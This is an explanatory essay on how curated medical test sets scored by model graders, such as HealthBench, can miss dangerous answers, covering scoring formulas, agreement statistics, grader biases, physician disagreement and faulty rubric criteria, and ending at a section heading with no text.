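# The limits of curated test sets and model graders for AI in high-stakes fields

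## How a curated test with a model grader works

AI systems now answer questions about symptoms, drugs, contracts and investments, where a wrong answer can harm someone's health or finances. Researchers often test these systems with a fixed set of questions written by experts. The system being tested is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to what people type, and it answers in its own words. A second language model, called the model grader or "LLM judge", checks each answer against requirements the experts also wrote, and a program adds up the points.

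The method has spread quickly in healthcare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases for work published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 134 healthcare studies that used a model grader, most often one of OpenAI's models.

A high total score doesn't rule out dangerous answers. The test may have a gap in coverage, meaning that no question or requirement addresses the danger, so it doesn't affect the score. There may also be a grader error, where a requirement does address the danger but the grader misreads the answer. A better grader reduces grader errors but doesn't fix gaps in coverage.

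### One question, from the case to the score

In an invented example, a physician writes a test case, which is one prompt in the test set, as a vignette, or short description of a patient. A 58-year-old man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, fell this afternoon and hit his head. His headache is getting worse, and he asks whether he can take ibuprofen and sleep it off. He may be bleeding inside his skull and should go to an emergency department now. The physician then writes a rubric, a list of criteria specific to this case, with points for each.

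| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the man to go to an emergency department now | +10 |
| Explains that warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely | +6 |
| Advises against ibuprofen | +5 |
| Names warning signs such as vomiting, confusion or weakness | +4 |
| Says that waiting until morning is acceptable | −9 |

In the rubrics for *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, a criterion can add at most 10 points and a penalty can subtract at most 10. Rubric writers are asked to make criteria yes-or-no wherever possible and to write them in full sentences, so that each makes sense on its own.

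The system under test writes its answer. The grader receives the conversation, the answer and a criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". The usual score for one answer is then:

score = (points of all criteria met, with penalties counted as negative) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

The denominator here is 25. An answer that sends the man to hospital, explains the warfarin and names the warning signs, but omits the ibuprofen, earns 20 points and scores 0.80. An answer that covers everything except the emergency department, and tells him he can wait until morning, earns 6 + 5 + 4 − 9 = 6 points and scores 0.24. An answer that only tells him to sleep it off scores −0.36.

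Evaluations differ in how they handle that negative number. In HealthBench, a large set of health conversations from OpenAI, evaluators average the scores over all cases and only then limit the average to the range 0 to 1, according to the protocol in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). The scoring code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each answer's score instead, as does the formula in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems summarise clinical evidence. If each negative score becomes zero, a system that tells the man to sleep it off scores no worse than one that gives a blank answer.

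Earlier medical tests avoided most of this process by using multiple-choice questions, which can be graded by checking the chosen letter against a key. Patients ask open-ended questions, though, and Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Fail* that these often have no single answer that anyone can verify. A multiple-choice version of the warfarin case would also list "go to an emergency department" as an option, when the case is mainly meant to test whether the system gives that advice unprompted. Counting the words an answer shares with a reference text doesn't help much either, because "do not take ibuprofen" contains every word of "take ibuprofen" but gives the opposite advice.

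The remaining option is to read the answers. Physicians do this best, but they are slow and expensive. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. The rubrics contained 41,180 criteria in total, with a median of 12 per summary, and the model grader received each criterion in a separate request. At one minute per criterion, a physician would need 686 hours, or about seventeen working weeks, and would have to start again for the next version of the model.

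### Where errors enter

The choice of cases comes first. The physician in the example imagined a patient who mentions that he takes warfarin, but many real patients would leave that out.

The wording of a prompt can also affect the model's answer. The same man might write "I take warfarin" or "I'm on something for my heart" and get different answers. Farrow and colleagues cite work in which another team rewrote HealthBench prompts until a model failed a criterion it had previously met.

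The criteria themselves can also miss errors. Suppose an answer meets all four positive criteria and adds that the man can take two aspirin for the pain while he waits. Taking aspirin with warfarin further raises the risk of bleeding, but the rubric has no line about aspirin, so even a flawless grader would give the answer 25 out of 25. Farrow and colleagues found this pattern in three medical test sets, where the rubrics worked best when a criterion named a fact to check and less well on additional errors that nobody had anticipated.

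A criterion can also be present but badly worded. Before using its rubrics, *EvidenceAgentBench* sent the grader an empty answer, for which every criterion should come back "not met". In 14 of 30 items, the grader marked the penalty for refusing to answer as met because it treated the empty answer as a refusal. *EvidenceAgentBench* rewrote the penalty to require an explicit refusal, and all 745 criteria then passed the check. The check is easy to run, but it catches only criteria that the grader marks as met when the answer is empty.

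The grader also makes mistakes. If an answer mentions in passing that most people with a bump on the head do fine after a night's rest, the nine-point penalty arguably applies, but a grader may well fail to apply it. Evaluators check how often this happens by comparing the grader's judgments with reference labels, which are experts' judgments of the same answers. Those labels can also be wrong.

The last step is to make a claim about safety based on the score. A system that leaves out the ibuprofen every time can have a mean score of 0.80, and so can one that gives four perfect answers in five and a worthless one in the fifth. The mean does not distinguish between these systems, even though only one of them is anywhere near safe.

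### What a clean result rules out

Suppose evaluators count failures instead of averaging scores, and find none in 500 cases drawn at random from real use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^500. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the evaluators can rule out rates above 0.6% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For samples larger than about 30, this limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. Even with this result, a service that handles a million such conversations a month could be failing in about 6,000 of them.

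*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests made of prompts that try to provoke harmful output. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.57%. A model that produces harm once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur rightly does not conclude that such tests are worthless, since 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of missing a harm that occurs once in a hundred prompts below 5%. The problem is limited to rare failures, which in medicine include many of the worst.

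The limit rises further when cases share a template, because those cases tend to succeed or fail together and so carry less information than their number suggests. In one of Kaur's calculations, with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. A set of 500 cases is then equivalent to roughly 147 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

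A result with no flagged failures also depends on how well the grader detects failures. Drug researchers use the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant reported, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to also ask how thorough the detection methods were. Likewise, if a grader flags only 60% of true failures, 500 cases without a flag are compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

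Even these weakened limits disappear for hand-picked cases. The rule of three requires a random sample of the population being studied, and a set of cases written by physicians isn't a random sample of what patients type. Suppose all 500 cases list the patient's drugs in full, and the system fails whenever a patient leaves one out. It passes all 500. In use, it fails 30% of users if 30% leave a drug out, and 90% if 90% do, but the test result is the same either way. Kaur argues more generally that a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption linking the test cases to real ones.

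The link between test prompts and real use can be measured. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had a vocabulary similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Some difference from ordinary use is expected, because the designers wrote the test prompts to imitate attacks. The figures also do not carry over to medical test sets.

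Picking cases by hand ensures that the test includes important cases a random sample could miss. A random sample of 500 health conversations might not include a head injury in a patient taking warfarin, but a physician can write that case into the test. A failure on it is real regardless of how the case was chosen, though hand-picking makes an absence of failures hard to interpret.

### Measuring the grader

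Suppose a physician and a model grader both mark the same 200 criteria, all of them positive requirements.

| | Physician: met | Physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Grader: not met | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They give the same verdict on 182 of 200, a raw agreement of 91%. That looks excellent until one asks how often they would agree without reading anything. Each marks 90% of criteria as met. Two people who did so at random would both say "met" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "not met" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the two have covered:

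kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest thinking in terms of disagreement, which I find no substitute for the formula but

 a useful companion to it: the pair disagree on 9% of criteria where luck alone would give 18%, so they have removed half of the chance disagreement.

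Similar raw agreement figures can therefore mean very different things. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a comparison of failures in AI shopping advice, reports raw agreement of 95.1%. But about 96% of the failures on each side fell into one category, so chance agreement was 93.0% and kappa was only 0.29. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, on patients' questions around surgery, reports lower raw agreement between grader and physicians, 93.1%, but a kappa of 0.852, which implies chance agreement of just over half. When one label dominates, however, kappa can be low even for graders who nearly always agree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa for that reason.

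The table also gives the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, if we take the physician's marks as the truth. Sensitivity is the share of bad items that the grader flags, here 11 of 20, or 55%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, here 9 of 180, or 5%. The grader therefore misses nearly half of the bad items, even though it agrees with the physician on 91% of all items.

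The F1 score for a label is the number of items that both raters gave that label, divided by the average number that each rater gave it. It is 171 ÷ 180 = 0.95 for "met" and 11 ÷ 20 = 0.55 for "not met". Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the two scores, 0.75, so the rare label counts as much as the common one.

Even macro F1 can favour the wrong grader. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two graders tested on 1,000 answers, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first grader caught 63 of these violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second scores higher on both accuracy and macro F1, even though it missed more violations. The paper recommends averaging sensitivity (the share of violations caught) and specificity (the share of acceptable answers passed), and the first grader scores higher on that measure. Where a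 missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, it seems wiser still to report both rates and let readers weigh them.

Two further measures suit scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, rather than from noise or differences between graders. A perfect value is 1. Paired AUROC is calculated from pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. It is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, with each tie counting as half. If the better answer scores higher in 30 of 100 pairs, ties in 60 and scores lower in 10, the paired AUROC is 0.60. Chance would give 0.5.

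A model grader's overall agreement with human raters can mask poor agreement on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three model graders with a consensus of human raters on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall and from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, sensibly concludes that evaluators should validate a grader separately on each criterion.

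Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, borrow the distinction between reliability and validity from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects what it was meant to measure. Agreement with human labels supports a grader's validity only if the labels are sound, and they often aren't. In Farrow and colleagues' study, two clinical reviewers judged, for each of 117 pairs of answers, whether a planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed on 81 pairs, or 69.2%. When experts differ that much, a grader's disagreement with any one of them is hard to count as a mistake.

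### Known biases of model graders

Some grader errors consistently favor one kind of answer, and these distort comparisons more than random errors do because they don't average out. The clearest example is a preference for longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen series answer 620 questions that physicians had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. Longer answers may be more complete, but completeness can't explain the result of another experiment the paper cites, in which long answers kept their high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

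In the same study, Ansari and colleagues measured how models rank their own answers. A model might rank its own answer first because it is the best, so for each answer they compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For all answers from the grader's model family, the gap was 1.27 places, though that figure includes the grader's own answers.

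Hiding the models' names does not remove this bias. The graders did not know which model had written each answer, and the bias shrank slightly when the researchers revealed the names. Style is a more likely cause, as a model may rate highly the phrasing, layout and kinds of evidence that it would have produced itself. The study establishes that the graders favour their own answers, but it does not settle which ranking is right because the physicians' review of these answers is still incomplete.

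Graders may also favor their own answers more when ranking than when scoring with a rubric. When the same eight models gave points instead of ranking the answers, two of them scored their own answers lower than the other graders did. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found the bias weaker with yes-or-no criteria than in head-to-head comparisons, but still present. On programming tasks, where running the code shows whether it works, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from an unrelated model. Such errors were uncommon, though, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on those tasks were correct.

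Pombal and colleagues had no such objective check on HealthBench, so they used the majority vote of five graders as the reference. Five of the twelve graders were, if anything, less lenient with their own answers than with those of unrelated models, but GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points too high out of 100. The largest distortions reached 10 points, enough to reorder the leading models. In a separate test on following instructions, a vote among graders from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. On HealthBench, penalties were more susceptible to the bias than positive criteria, and criteria about emergency referrals were more susceptible than those about accuracy.

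## HealthBench and the people and models that grade it

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and several later medical tests borrow its design. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten criteria per conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised across 60 countries helped build it. Some conversations came from language models and others from people trying to make a model fail. They imitate many kinds of patients and clinicians, in several languages, but they are not a random sample of real use.

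The grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Every criterion belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. OpenAI did not label the conversations by medical specialty, so *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used a language model to screen them by content for a mental-health subset.

Three newer tests use the same kind of rubric.

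| Test | Test cases | Criteria | Criteria per case | Who wrote the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | 9.7 | Physicians |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | 1,135 | 2.2 | Physicians |
| LiveMedBench | 2,756 | 16,702 | 6.1 | A language model, from physicians' replies |
| MentalHealthBench | 1,215 | 5,262 | 4.3 | Experts |

HealthBench Professional uses real chats by clinicians, and its developers recommend the newer GPT-5.4 as grader. MentalHealthBench covers eleven languages. Dixit and Hosseini report in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) that penalties make up 39% of its criteria.

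Once a test is public, its cases can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well on material they have already seen. To avoid this, *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online medical communities, two of them Chinese, where verified physicians answer questions. One model separates each discussion into the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice. A second checks the advice against medical literature and discards the case if the literature contradicts any of it. A small model then turns the advice into criteria with points. Of the 38 models tested, 32 scored lower on cases newer than their training data than on the full set. Collecting cases this quickly limits what the criteria cover, since they come from what a physician happened to write in a forum reply. If the reply doesn't mention a danger, the criteria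 probably won't either.

### How closely the grader matches physicians

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marks with physicians' marks on the same answers. The grader reached a macro F1 of 0.709, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) calculated an overall physician score of 0.672 on the same data. These figures are the basis for the claim that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

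The result supports using GPT-4.1 as one more physician on these criteria, since the marks would be about as consistent as before. It is much weaker evidence that the marks are right. Suppose, to simplify, that every item has a correct verdict and each physician independently gets 13% of items wrong. Two physicians would then differ on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 22.6% of items, which is close to the real rate in HealthBench. A perfect grader would match any one physician 87% of the time. A grader that matched a physician only 77% of the time, as another physician does, would itself be wrong on about 13% of items.

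The grader doesn't match physicians on every benchmark. On LiveMedBench, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.76 against two physicians, who reached 0.89 against each other. The check covered only 50 cases and 292 criteria, but many of the criteria name one specific fact, which presumably makes physicians less likely to disagree.

Results that seem to favor model graders over physicians also need care. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians mark an answer to each. The physicians' F1 against each other was 0.756. A group that included physicians then settled their disagreements, and nine grader configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled labels. The comparison is uneven because the models were scored against labels from which a second review had removed many individual mistakes, while each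 physician was scored against the other's raw marks. A fair comparison would score individual physicians against settled labels that they had no part in making.

OpenAI's check is also limited to 34 "consensus" criteria, which are worded generally enough to recur across many conversations. Nearly all of the other 48,528 apply to one conversation each, and GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on those is unknown.

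Even on the consensus criteria, a single summary figure can leave out a lot. To find a grader for a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar, *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) compared five candidates on 6,853 items from OpenAI's check. The table shows results for three of them, and for a rule that marks everything "met", on items where the physicians agreed. The last column is derived from the others.

| Grader | Overall agreement | Agreement where physicians said "met" | Agreement where physicians said "not met" | Macro F1 |
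|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 |
| gpt-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 |

A rule that ignores the answer has higher overall agreement than two of these graders. Macro F1 gives that rule a low score, but it still ranks Llama-4 Maverick first, even though Maverick passes more than half of the criteria that physicians said the answer had failed. It ranks gpt-5, which catches the most failures, last. Graders with a macro F1 of around 0.7 can therefore miss failures at very different rates, so OpenAI's 0.709 for GPT-4.1 doesn't show whether it misses many or few. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b partly because it marks criteria as met about as often as physicians do, and partly because anyone can run it and reproduce the scores.

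### Where physicians disagree

OpenAI published the physicians' marks from its check, so others could study their disagreements. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 judgments, which cover 29,511 items. An item is one criterion applied to one answer, and 94% of items have marks from exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of items. Since they mark a criterion "met" 77% of the time, they would disagree on about 35% by chance alone, so kappa is only about 0.36.

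One might suspect that some physicians are strict and others lenient, or that some criteria are simply hard to satisfy. A variance decomposition estimates how much each explanation contributes. It starts by turning every "met" into 1 and every "not met" into 0, and then treats each mark as a sum:

mark = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

The marks are 0 or 1 and average 0.758, so their total variance is 0.758 × 0.242, or about 0.18. The model estimates how much physicians' averages differ after adjusting for the criteria they marked, and how much criteria differ after adjusting for who marked them. The residual is the variance that neither explains.

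| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of each variance gives the typical size of the effect. A physician's rate of "met" votes typically differs from the average by about 7 percentage points, and a criterion's by about 17. Some physicians are stricter than others, but this explains very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points.

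The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers. Borgohain and Mariathas largely treat it as disagreement, describing it as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. But if one answer sends a patient to hospital and another doesn't, their marks on that criterion will differ even when every physician agrees. The published figures allow a rough separation. Two marks on the same item differ about 22% of the time, and for marks of 0 and 1 the variance within an item is half that rate, or 0.11. That is around 60% of the total variance, so disagreement about the same answer is still the largest component, but it is smaller than 81.8%.

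Most attempts to predict which items physicians would disagree on failed. Disagreement varied little with medical specialty, and a model trained on numerical representations of the text did no better than chance. Although some criteria are much harder to meet than others, few are much more disputed. The criterion being graded explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

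Borderline answers produced more disagreement. Physicians split on 38.5% of items in the group of answers with the lowest pass rates, below 50%, and on 1.9% in the group with pass rates above 94%. Part of this pattern is built in, because pass rates and disagreement are calculated from the same marks, so an answer that every physician passes can't show disagreement. The effect remained in an analysis that avoided most of this circularity, but it explained only about 3% of the variation. Evaluators usually compare good models on borderline answers, where the reference labels are least reliable.

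Missing information was the other factor that mattered. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Where the user had left out something relevant or phrased the question ambiguously, physicians later split on 28.0% of items, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (an odds ratio of 2.55). Where the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, they split on 13.4% of items, an odds ratio of 1.01 against the same baseline. Physicians seem to disagree more about how a model should respond to a user who hasn't said enough than about how it should handle an open medical question.

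Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling these gaps when writing test cases. That would make the labels more consistent but the test less like real use. The man with the head injury may well not mention his warfarin, and the test should measure whether a model asks about it. A better remedy might be to keep the incomplete cases and have the physicians agree beforehand on what a good reply looks like. In any case, the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

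No physician marked the same item twice, so we don't know how much of the remaining disagreement can be explained at all. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who looked again at slides with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent with themselves here, better criteria would not remove that part of the disagreement.

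### Replacing the grader

A grader can match GPT-4.1's level of agreement with physicians and still produce quite different scores. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used two other models, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, to grade gpt-oss-120b's HealthBench answers, and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published for gpt-oss-120b.

| Grader | Full test | Hard subset | Consensus criteria only |
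|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's run) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers, so the 9.4-point gap between their scores on the full test is due to the grader alone. Apertus-70B, an openly developed Swiss model, gained about as much from the medical training that the study set out to test. The comparison with GPT-4.1 isolates the grader's effect less well because OpenAI graded a different set of answers from the same model. But OpenAI's answers would have to be much worse to explain the gap, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues point out that their run, which used brief reasoning, scored higher than OpenAI's run with long reasoning.

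The differences between graders also vary in direction. Gemma scored the model 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full test but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that Gemma is more lenient on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on the general ones, so no single correction can convert scores from one grader to another. Yet Gemma passed the check against physicians, with a macro F1 of 0.698 against their 0.672. That check covers only the general criteria, on which Gemma is strict, so it doesn't detect Gemma's leniency on the conversation-specific ones.

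Replacing the grader doesn't always matter this much. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with o3, another OpenAI model, and the average score on each of the five groups of criteria changed by less than one point out of 100. Models from the same company may well grade similarly, so this is weaker reassurance than it seems. Farrow and colleagues had three graders from different model families compare pairs of HealthBench answers, and all three agreed on whether the result was a win, tie or loss for 37.7% of pairs.

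The grading prompt also affects how closely model graders match physicians. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models grade 1,000 HealthBench items and used 799 of them in the final comparison. The models' majority verdict reached a macro F1 of 0.619 against physicians with the official HealthBench grading prompt, and about 0.06 higher with HealthBench's criteria in a plainer format.

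Han and Kim mainly wanted to know whether disagreement among graders could be used to repair unclear criteria. They found the criteria on which the five models differed most and had another model rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, this made the graders agree more with each other but no more with human experts. On HealthBench, it didn't detectably improve either kind of agreement, and macro F1 against physicians fell by 0.023, a drop small enough to be chance. The model rewrote only five HealthBench criteria, so the test was small. Still, the news result is a reason for caution about treating consensus among a panel of graders as evidence that they are right.

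Comparisons made with a single grader are more reliable. Hisada and colleagues scored nine models on two versions of their test, and the average change between versions was 0.036 with one grader and 0.035 with another. The two graders still gave different verdicts on 14% of individual criteria.

### Faults in the criteria

The criteria used to judge graders also contain mistakes. When Hisada and colleagues had Japanese physicians review their 79 conversations line by line, more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for giving desirable first-aid instructions. In another case, a single rubric awarded 7 points for telling the user to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice, so even a flawless grader would apply both. The contradiction apparently arose because several physicians had contributed criteria that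 nobody reconciled.

Other criteria were correct only in some countries. In a case of acute chest pain originally written in Brazilian Portuguese, the rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call the Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues collected 54 answers to a Japanese translation, and none earned those points, but 48 did after they changed the criterion to Japan's number, 119. One answer by Claude Opus 5.5 that told the user to call 119 and not to drive scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the full set of adapted criteria.

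Such changes have little effect on how models rank. Across 18 models, Kendall's tau between the translated and adapted versions was 0.817, so about 91% of model pairs stayed in the same order. But in conversations that were identical in both versions, 17.7% of verdicts flipped on criteria whose wording had changed. Some of these flips come from inconsistency in the grader, since 7.3% of verdicts also flipped on criteria that had not changed.

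RIFT, a list of ways rubrics fail, makes it possible to look for faults more systematically. Researchers at the company Snorkel AI developed it from the theory of educational testing. Dixit and Hosseini applied its original eight failure modes to medical tests. The examples below are invented and use the earlier case of the man on warfarin.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The criterion depends on taste | "Gives good advice about the headache" |
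| Non-atomic | It bundles several requirements into one | "Explains the bleeding risk and advises against ibuprofen" |
| Ungrounded | It requires a fact but doesn't supply it | "States the correct risk of bleeding" |
| Misaligned or rigid | It rewards the wrong thing or is needlessly narrow | "Names the drug that reverses warfarin" |
| Missing criteria | The rubric omits something the question calls for | Nothing about going to hospital |
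| Hackable | An answer can collect points without being better | A point for every warning sign listed, however unlikely |
| Low-signal | The rubric barely separates good answers from bad | Most points go to politeness and clear layout |
| Redundant | It scores the same thing more than once | Two criteria for advising against ibuprofen |

Dixit and Hosseini used GPT-5.4 to check HealthBench Professional for these faults. It flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, 40.7% as subjective, 29.6% as non-atomic and 23.3% as ungrounded. It also flagged something missing from the rubrics of 97.7% of the conversations, and labeled 89.7% of them low-signal.

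Those numbers depend heavily on which model reviews the rubrics, which weakens what would otherwise be a damning result. Among five models, the share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, the share of hackable rubrics from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the share of low-signal rubrics from 12.4% to 89.7%. The models also disagreed about which criteria were at fault, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the failure mode. They seem able to apply a rubric consistently without agreeing on whether it is good, since kappa was between 0.74 and 0.88 when they marked whether answers met those same criteria.

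Dixit and Hosseini therefore also report the faults that at least three of the five models flagged. By that measure, 55.9% of criteria are misaligned or rigid, 20.6% ungrounded, 16.4% subjective and 11.3% non-atomic. A majority vote reduces the influence of any one model, but it can't correct a tendency that most of them share.

There is some evidence that models are too quick to find fault with rubrics. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in 60 expert-written rubrics, mostly outside medicine, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify them. It was right 56.7% of the time across the damaged rubrics and the undamaged originals, but recognised only 18% of the originals as sound. It was especially prone to calling rubrics misaligned, and two thirds of those verdicts were wrong. The medical study used different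 rubrics and a different model, but "misaligned or rigid" is also the most common fault reported in HealthBench Professional's criteria, so I would treat the 55.9% as an upper estimate until physicians have checked a sample.

Aich and colleagues did better with a statistical classifier, which identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time. But the classifier compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which someone checking a new rubric would not have. Aich and colleagues' version of RIFT adds a ninth failure mode, for rubrics that give the most points to the least important criteria.

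### Splitting bundled criteria

A fault in a benchmark doesn't necessarily change its scores. Dixit and Hosseini tested whether non-atomic criteria, which list several requirements, affect scores. In an experiment they call split-and-regrade, they made each requirement a separate criterion, divided the original points equally, and had the same grader mark the same answers again.

Suppose the rubric for the head injury gives 8 points for naming "at least one of" four warning signs: vomiting, confusion, weakness and trouble speaking. An answer that names only vomiting earns all 8. After the criterion is split into four, each sign is worth 2 points, so the same answer earns 2. If the answer earns the other 12 of the rubric's 20 points, its score falls from 1.00 to 0.70.

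| Bundled criterion | The answer contains | Points before the split | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 for at least one of four signs | One sign | 8 | 2 |
| +8 for all four signs | Three signs | 0 | 6 |
| −8 for at least one of four dangerous suggestions | One suggestion | −8 | −2 |

Splitting an "all of" criterion instead raises the score, because it allows partial credit. Both effects reverse for penalties. An answer that makes one of four dangerous suggestions loses 8 points under the original rule but only 2 after the split, so its score rises. These predictions help check the experiment because, if the grader had merely become stricter on the second reading, scores would have fallen for both "at least one of" and "all of" criteria.

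The scores moved as predicted. In HealthBench Professional conversations with a split "at least one of" criterion, answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 8.4 points out of 100 when the same model graded them and 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 did. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them. The losses occurred because some answers satisfied exactly one item on the list, as happened with 52 of the 219 "at least one of" criteria that the researchers could split automatically.

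The effect is smaller over the whole test because most conversations have no bundled criterion. Dixit and Hosseini split every bundle and compared six models on the same 512 conversations. Scores fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another, but the order of the models did not change under either. When they added a seventh model on a smaller set of conversations, two models only 0.3 points apart swapped places under one of the graders. The ranking is therefore stable as long as the gaps between models are larger than 0.3 points. Splitting matters more to a hospital that requires a minimum score. If the minimum were 50, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would exceed it by three or four points before the split but by only one or two after it, under one grader.

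On MentalHealthBench, splitting mostly raised scores, by up to 1.8 points. The effect reversed because penalties make up 53% of that test's "at least one of" criteria, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. On LiveMedBench, scores changed by less than one point, partly because answers rarely satisfied exactly one item on a list. The automatic method for finding bundles was also less reliable on LiveMedBench. Two models audited its splits and judged 27% and 73% of them sound.

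Dixit and Hosseini say that a changed score doesn't prove the original rule wrong, since the physician may have intended "at least one of". Suppose the rubric gives 8 points for telling the man to do at least one of four things: call an ambulance, have someone drive him to hospital, take a taxi, or go to the emergency department next door. He needs only one way to get there. Splitting the criterion into four 2-point criteria would take 6 points from an answer that correctly gives him one, and reward an answer that lists all four. The case for splitting is stronger for warning signs, because a man who knows only about vomiting may ignore sudden confusion.

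They nevertheless advise test makers to write bundled requirements as separate criteria, which goes further than the experiment justifies. Nobody has yet asked clinicians which version of the scores better matches the quality of the answers. Until then, an easier precaution could be for physicians who write a list to state whether one item is enough, and why.

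## Known errors planted in medical answers

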